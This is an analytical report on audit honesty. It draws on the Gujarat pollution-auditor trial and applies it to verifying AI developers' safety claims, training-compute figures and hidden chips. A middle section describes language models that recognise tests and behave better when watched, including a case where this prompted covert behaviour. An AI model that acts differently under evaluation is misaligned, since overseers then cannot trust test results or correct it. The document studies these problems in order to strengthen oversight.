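For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, at the same places in the plant. In the table, these re-checks are taken as the true values, and a reading counts as "just under the limit" if it was between 75% and 100% of the limit.

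| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | One unannounced round near the end, for research only | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
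| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that re-checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. What this meant for someone reading an audit is easy to work out. Under the usual system, re-checkers found 56% of all readings within the limit, but auditors reported 85%. If auditors never failed a clean reading, the share of passes that were false was

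29 ÷ 85 ≈ 34%

Under the reformed system, the same calculation gives about 5 ÷ 67, or 8%. The share of passes that were false therefore fell from about one in three to about one in twelve.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors cannot explain the result. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

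The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed, but the timing of the results suggests that the bonus may have helped. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose sharply just as this scheme began. The bonus started at all these plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise, but Duflo and colleagues found no similar rise at the other plants.

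Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

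The dirtiest plants reacted most because they had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

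### AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors

The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The Gujarat results suggest that qualifications, time limits and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to make such audits honest. California's planned register of AI auditors relies on rules about independence, which may also prove insufficient.

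In a version of the Gujarat reform for AI, developers might pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay auditors a fixed fee. The public body would also decide which auditor went to which company. A second team would repeat some of the tests without notice, and auditors whose results it confirmed would earn more. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit AI, because a new auditor would have to learn how a developer trains, tests and runs its models.

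But pollution is much easier to re-check than AI safety. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and re-checkers measured it with the same standard methods, typically about ten days apart. Two honest teams testing an AI model may ask different questions and get different answers, and the developer may have changed the model between tests. Paying auditors to agree with a second team could therefore encourage both teams to run only familiar tests.

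Another problem is that there are only a few frontier developers, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them. In the trial's first year, by contrast, 42 audit firms shared the work, and auditors wanted more of the reformed audits than there were plants. If only three firms were qualified to audit a developer, it would soon know all of them, and their staff might hope to work for it one day. On the other hand, a few large auditors with valuable reputations could lose more from a false report. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument in principle but note that in the United States, even very concentrated audit and ratings markets have not kept reports reliable without government oversight.

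The regulator also had real power over the plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them at least once. An honest AI audit that only the company's own board sees might still help the directors, but it would not put the company under the regulatory pressure that gave Gujarat's dirtiest plants a reason to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues say their results may not hold in other sectors, and nobody should expect false AI audits to fall by the same 80%. But their more general finding probably carries over: the same auditors become more honest when the client no longer hires them and someone checks their work. The reform cost only about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of reducing pollution, although an AI audit would cost far more. The larger obstacle may be political. In 2013 the four economists knew of no other market where someone other than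 the audited company hired the auditor. In 2002, three former heads of the US financial regulator had asked Congress for a smaller reform, requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and Congress declined.

### Undiscovered cheats and willing volunteers

Most of the cases in this comparison share a basic flaw as evidence: a false report enters the record only if someone discovers it. Suppose two treaties each receive 20 false reports, and inspectors under the first catch ten while readers under the second catch one. Judging by the exposed cases alone, false reporting would seem ten times as common under the first treaty. The list of exposed violations may be much longer for the nuclear treaty than for biological weapons partly because people looked harder. Gujarat's trial largely avoids this problem because the re-checkers tested plants that nobody had accused.

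Governments also tend to accept strong review when they have little to hide, as with the Additional Protocol, so their clean records make inspection look more effective than it is. Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013 are more informative because both accepted inspection under military pressure. Inspectors with wide access and foreign intelligence uncovered much of Iraq's programme within months, while those in Syria, who depended on Assad's cooperation, missed a hidden arsenal for a decade.

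Stricter review may also drive reporters away. North Korea responded to the demand for a special inspection by announcing that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the worst reporters leave, outsiders know less than they did before.

In Gujarat, stricter audits made no clear difference to how many plants filed. In the first year, 70% of plants under the stricter system filed an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, 70% and 64% did. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. But these plants were legally required to file, and the regulator could close those that didn't. Even so, roughly three in ten filed nothing, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the usual system, the dirtiest plants were among those that didn't file.

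A voluntary AI scheme cannot require companies to keep reporting. If the OECD began to verify companies' reports, a company with something to hide could stop filing the following year.

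## What a statement about AI safety can show, claim by claim

The claims in a single system card can range from ones anyone could check in a minute to ones nobody outside the company could check. The table lists seven claims a developer might make, starting with the easiest to check. A government could make the same claims about its own AI projects, but fewer outsiders could demand the evidence.

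| Claim | What the statement alone supports | What would check it | Who could get that evidence now | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have a safety policy | That the policy exists, if it is public | The document | Anyone | Whether staff follow it |
| We ran this test | That the company probably did, since a specific lie carries legal risk | Test logs, staff, outside testers | Auditors the company invites, the EU's AI Office, a court | Tests the company ran but left out |
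| The test gave this result | What the company says it found, under conditions it chose | A second team repeating the test on the same model | The same people, or anyone if the model and the test are public | How the model behaves outside the test |
| This safeguard works | That the company says it has one | Determined attempts to defeat it, records of past failures | Anyone who can use a released model, but only invited testers for an internal one | Attacks that nobody has tried |
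| Our model weights are secure | That the company says it protects them | Simulated break-ins, access records, interviews | Security specialists the company hires | A theft that nobody noticed |
| We used no more than this much computing | That this is the company's own figure | Chip counts, electricity records, logs, repeating part of the training | The company, its cloud provider if it has one, and regulators in part | Work at other sites |
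| We have no undeclared model or serious incident | That the company knows of none, or won't admit to one | A full account of its chips and their use, plus staff, victims and intelligence | Nobody in full | Copies, secret sites and incidents that nobody noticed |

### Policies, tests and the right model

To find out whether staff follow a policy, someone has to compare it with records of what they did. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the second of which would include this comparison. The auditors would read release checklists and decision records, interview staff in several departments and repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose cherry-picked results. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more, and one at the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, both of which a leading developer can easily afford.

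An auditor at the lowest level might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful, but it covers only one system and one kind of danger.

Auditors also need to know that the model they test is the one customers use. A developer could give them a more cautious version, and the results would then apply only to that version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the tested model's files match those in use. Simple versions of this should be available soon, but existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded government.

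### How a true test result can mislead

A weak test proves little, even when it is run on the right model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes safety testing as an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

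A test that finds no problem is reassuring only if it would have caught one, which is a separate claim and often harder to support. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic made both claims about its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own, and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the company's assessment.

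A developer would truthfully report the same clean test result whether or not some flawed models recognized the test, but the result is weaker evidence of safety if they did. Suppose that 10% of models have a certain dangerous flaw and that a test exposes it in 80% of those models. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to about 2%. If half of the flawed models that the test would have exposed behave well because they recognize it as a test, it exposes only 40% of flawed models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%.

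Many models can recognize tests to some degree. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model often showed awareness of being tested but did not always put this into words, so testers can't rule out such awareness by reading the model's written reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

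*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results on how much a model's reasoning about being tested changes what it does. In one set of experiments, researchers added or removed this reasoning, which changed how often the model acted covertly. A similar experiment on openly available reasoning models found small effects at most.

The largest recent comparison also gives mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 openly available models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and 35 of them received harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests but only 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, which fits the paper's warning that test scores can overstate safety. However,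 they complied even less often, with 12.2% of requests, when told that the situation was real. In a separate experiment, one model refused outright 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. An artificial-looking test might therefore make some models seem more dangerous than they are.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and no standard discount to the results will correct for this. A developer's report would be more useful if it stated whether the developer looked for signs that the model had recognized the test, and what happened when the developer tried to remove them. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders would need access to the model's internals to repeat such a check, and developers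 of closed models rarely give them that access.

### Safeguards and stolen copies

Even a hundred failed attacks can't prove that a safeguard works, because a single later success could disprove it. A developer can make its claim easier to test by saying how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and what they were trying to make the model do. Auditors can learn more if the developer lets them switch the safeguard off. If the model refuses a dangerous request either way, the test provides little evidence that the safeguard works.

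Incidents can also undermine a sincere claim. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It said recent break-ins during security tests had made it less certain. The new rating is more believable because it is less flattering, but it is still the company's own judgement.

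Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of plutonium. If someone steals plutonium, inspectors should eventually find that some is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The company has to rely on records of who opened the file and where data went, and a skilled intruder may alter those records. Simulated break-ins can reveal weaknesses, but they can't rule out an earlier theft. Companies also have good reason not to publish details of their security, so a confidential audit suits claims about it better than a public report.

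### Checking how much computing a developer used

Computing is the part of AI development that most resembles a treaty-limited weapon, because it needs large numbers of specialized chips. Developers' duties under Californian and EU law depend on how much computing they use in training, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively, but regulators have no independent technical means of checking developers' figures. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on what companies report.

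Someone who knows how many chips a company has can at least estimate whether its figure is possible:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time

An H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10^15 operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days and California's in about 290. A developer with 1,000 H100s could not have trained a model above California's threshold in a year, whatever it reported.

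Researchers have proposed many ways to obtain the inputs for this sum. The table takes most of its readiness ratings from Ansari, who assessed 20 methods. A rating of "soon" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The last column draws largely on *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which examines what a rival could learn from such monitoring.

| Proposal | What it could show | Readiness | What else it could reveal |
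|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Soon, and customs data are usable now | How much computing a country or company has |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Soon, using software | Which sites have chips, including military ones |
| Data centre inspections | Whether declared chips are there | Now | How a developer connects its chips, and which sites do military work |
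| Electricity records | That a large site exists and is busy | Now, for rough estimates | How reliable a country's computing is, and how fast it could expand |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Now | Customers' plans |
| Recorders on a data centre's network | What data went in and out | Months to build, longer to install widely | When a developer works and on what scale |
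| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread | How often a developer runs experiments |

A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then answer for it.

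Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but the computers' operators were not trying to disguise it. Ansari found no systematic tests of such software against operators who were trying to disguise their training.

The more ambitious proposals rely on records that a developer can't change later. During training, the hardware would regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and calculate a short code from it. The developer would hand over the codes but keep the copies. Inspectors could later repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training from the saved copy. If the developer had altered the copy or misdescribed the work, the results would not match.

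*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making such records at the link between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids having to trust every chip inside. Inspectors would still have to compare this raw evidence of computing use with the developer's declaration and the rules.

Even an accurate figure for training compute may become a worse measure of a model's danger each year, because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing. Ansari lists several ways to stay under a threshold, such as training an existing model further or transferring abilities from a larger one. A developer can also let a finished model use more computing on each answer, which improves its performance without new training.

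### Why "nothing else exists" is the hardest claim

The last of the seven claims in the table concerns completeness. Each of the other six names something an auditor can examine, but an auditor has no starting point for finding a hidden model. A model is only a file, so someone can copy it in secret, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the cost of using or modifying an openly available large model on a small scale at only thousands of dollars.

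Since inspectors can't search for a file, most proposals have them look for the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how small a site can get before outsiders stop noticing it:

| Size of site (H100s or equivalent) | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large water-cooling equipment, unusual for such a small building, and 10 megawatts of power |
| 1,000 | Air cooling that is hard to tell from an ordinary building's |
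| 100 | Almost nothing, because the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The detection limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Sales records can help where satellites fail. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. One percent of those could pass the EU threshold in a month if they were as powerful as H100s and worked together. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used.

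A complete chip register would mean that inspectors had to search only for chips sold before the register began. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Neither approach would reveal a secret model on chips that a company had declared for other work. Inspectors would also need logs or meters on those chips to detect it.

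Counting chips does not reveal serious incidents, which may involve a permitted model on a declared computer. Evidence of these incidents comes from company logs, staff and victims. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims, while Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them. Unexpected informants can also help, though an overseer cannot plan on them. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and nuclear inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations.

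A developer could make a narrower claim that auditors could test, such as that it had accounted for all the computing at its declared sites and found no undisclosed training above a stated size. Auditors at the third of Brundage and colleagues' four levels could confirm something like this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought such audits might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

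### Are workable checks near?

Harack and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers, conclude that governments could already verify some agreements, such as a joint project to which several countries contribute money and chips. Governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres may compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The researchers expect much less progress on AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret.

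The optimism about data centres rests on two ideas. First, governments would not have to wait for new chips. Some leading chips already have security features that can prove which code they ran, and engineers could add recording devices to the network around other chips. Designing and installing these devices might take as little as several months of focused work, although nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be to install them at scale. Second, rival governments could build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each would send encrypted records there, computers would check the records against the rules, and only the result would leave the centre.

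These researchers assumed that verification would be difficult because developers could spread training over many small sites, methods would improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use the same technology. But they also assumed strong political will, and without it they expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable.

Scher and Thiergart share some of this hope but stress that most methods need years of research, and that inspectors would have to do the checking until the methods are ready. Ansari worries more about timing. If work on chip meters began now, they would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries might make advanced chips, and the few manufacturers that governments can now watch would matter less.

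In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools with possible AI versions. Of the three she examined closely, she rated a shared database of public information the most feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gave voluntary reports by companies a middling rating. She rated full lists of the hardware in each data centre lowest, because they would require an authority that could demand them. However, these lists would do the most to show whether a declaration was complete.

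Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on a database of 33 arms control treaties. Countries with a two-party treaty inspected each other in 95% of cases, while treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors about half the time. The paper proposes a new agency organized like the chemical weapons inspectorate. It would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection.

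Automatic triggers would address a weakness of the chemical weapons treaty, whose members have never been willing to request a challenge inspection. But they would work only if false alarms were rare, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would wrongly suggest AI training. If most alarms were caused by ordinary computing, governments would soon want to switch the triggers off.

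### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, doubts that better technology will settle the matter. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Protecting commercial secrets can also limit verification, and was part of why the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons ban.

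AI could worsen the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. The same data centre may be used to train a medical model in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon, so records that show whether it stayed within a limit may also show what else it does. A country that fears spying will restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI adds to the problem because software that detects a forbidden training run in electricity data might also reveal a rival's development schedule. Governments would have to consider what future software might extract from records they hand over today.

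Daley's argument doesn't show that governments must choose between secrecy and verification. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Computing is harder to inspect this way, because the evidence of how much work a chip did is mixed up with the work itself. The neutral data centre would serve the same purpose as the covers and, if it worked, would answer much of his objection. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

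Daley wants each monitoring method to reveal as little as possible beyond the fact it is meant to check. He also wants the inspected country to be able to see what the monitors collected and kept, and he suggests that rivals test the equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban that governments agreed on in the 1990s, which would be far too long for AI.

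Technology also can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. A country that expects to win the AI race may not want even harmless monitoring, because it would warn its rivals. Daley's example agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance, assumes that neither expects a small lead to last.

### What carries over from arms control and climate reporting

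The largest AI data centres, like missile bases, are hard to hide, and their equipment depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three companies make the specialized memory. Governments that controlled these suppliers could learn a lot about new chips without entering a data centre.

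AI's resemblance to biology is less helpful to inspectors. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a group of chips can serve a hospital or an army, so inspectors cannot tell what the equipment is for just by finding it. Sarin has no civilian use, so chemical inspectors in Syria could treat its presence alone as evidence of chemical weapons. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, using tests whose results experts still interpret differently.

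Training computation, like emissions in an inventory, is estimated by multiplying an activity by a rate. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and still miss an activity that nobody recorded. Air samples can sometimes reveal such an omission in an emissions inventory, but running a model leaves no comparable trace. Reviewers have to look at electricity use, heat and chip sales instead, which works only for large sites.

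AI also changes much faster. Chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months. A computing limit that captured every dangerous model when governments signed an agreement could miss many dangerous models by the time inspectors were trained. Proposals for AI treaties therefore usually include regular revision of the limit, and under one proposal, members would review it at least once a year. Lowering the limit would bring more and smaller sites under the rules, which are the hardest to find.

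Private companies own most of the leading models and the data centres that run them. Governments therefore depend on the companies for facts and compete with them for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that paid inspectors' usual salaries would struggle to keep people who could tell when a developer was misleading it.

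Private ownership creates useful records of computing that the developer doesn't control. A cloud provider tracks how many chips each customer uses so that it can bill them, and a chip maker knows what it sold. These firms may want to protect a good customer, but they have less reason than the developer to understate how much computing the developer uses. This check is weakest for a developer that owns its data centres, because no cloud provider has a separate record of how those chips were used.
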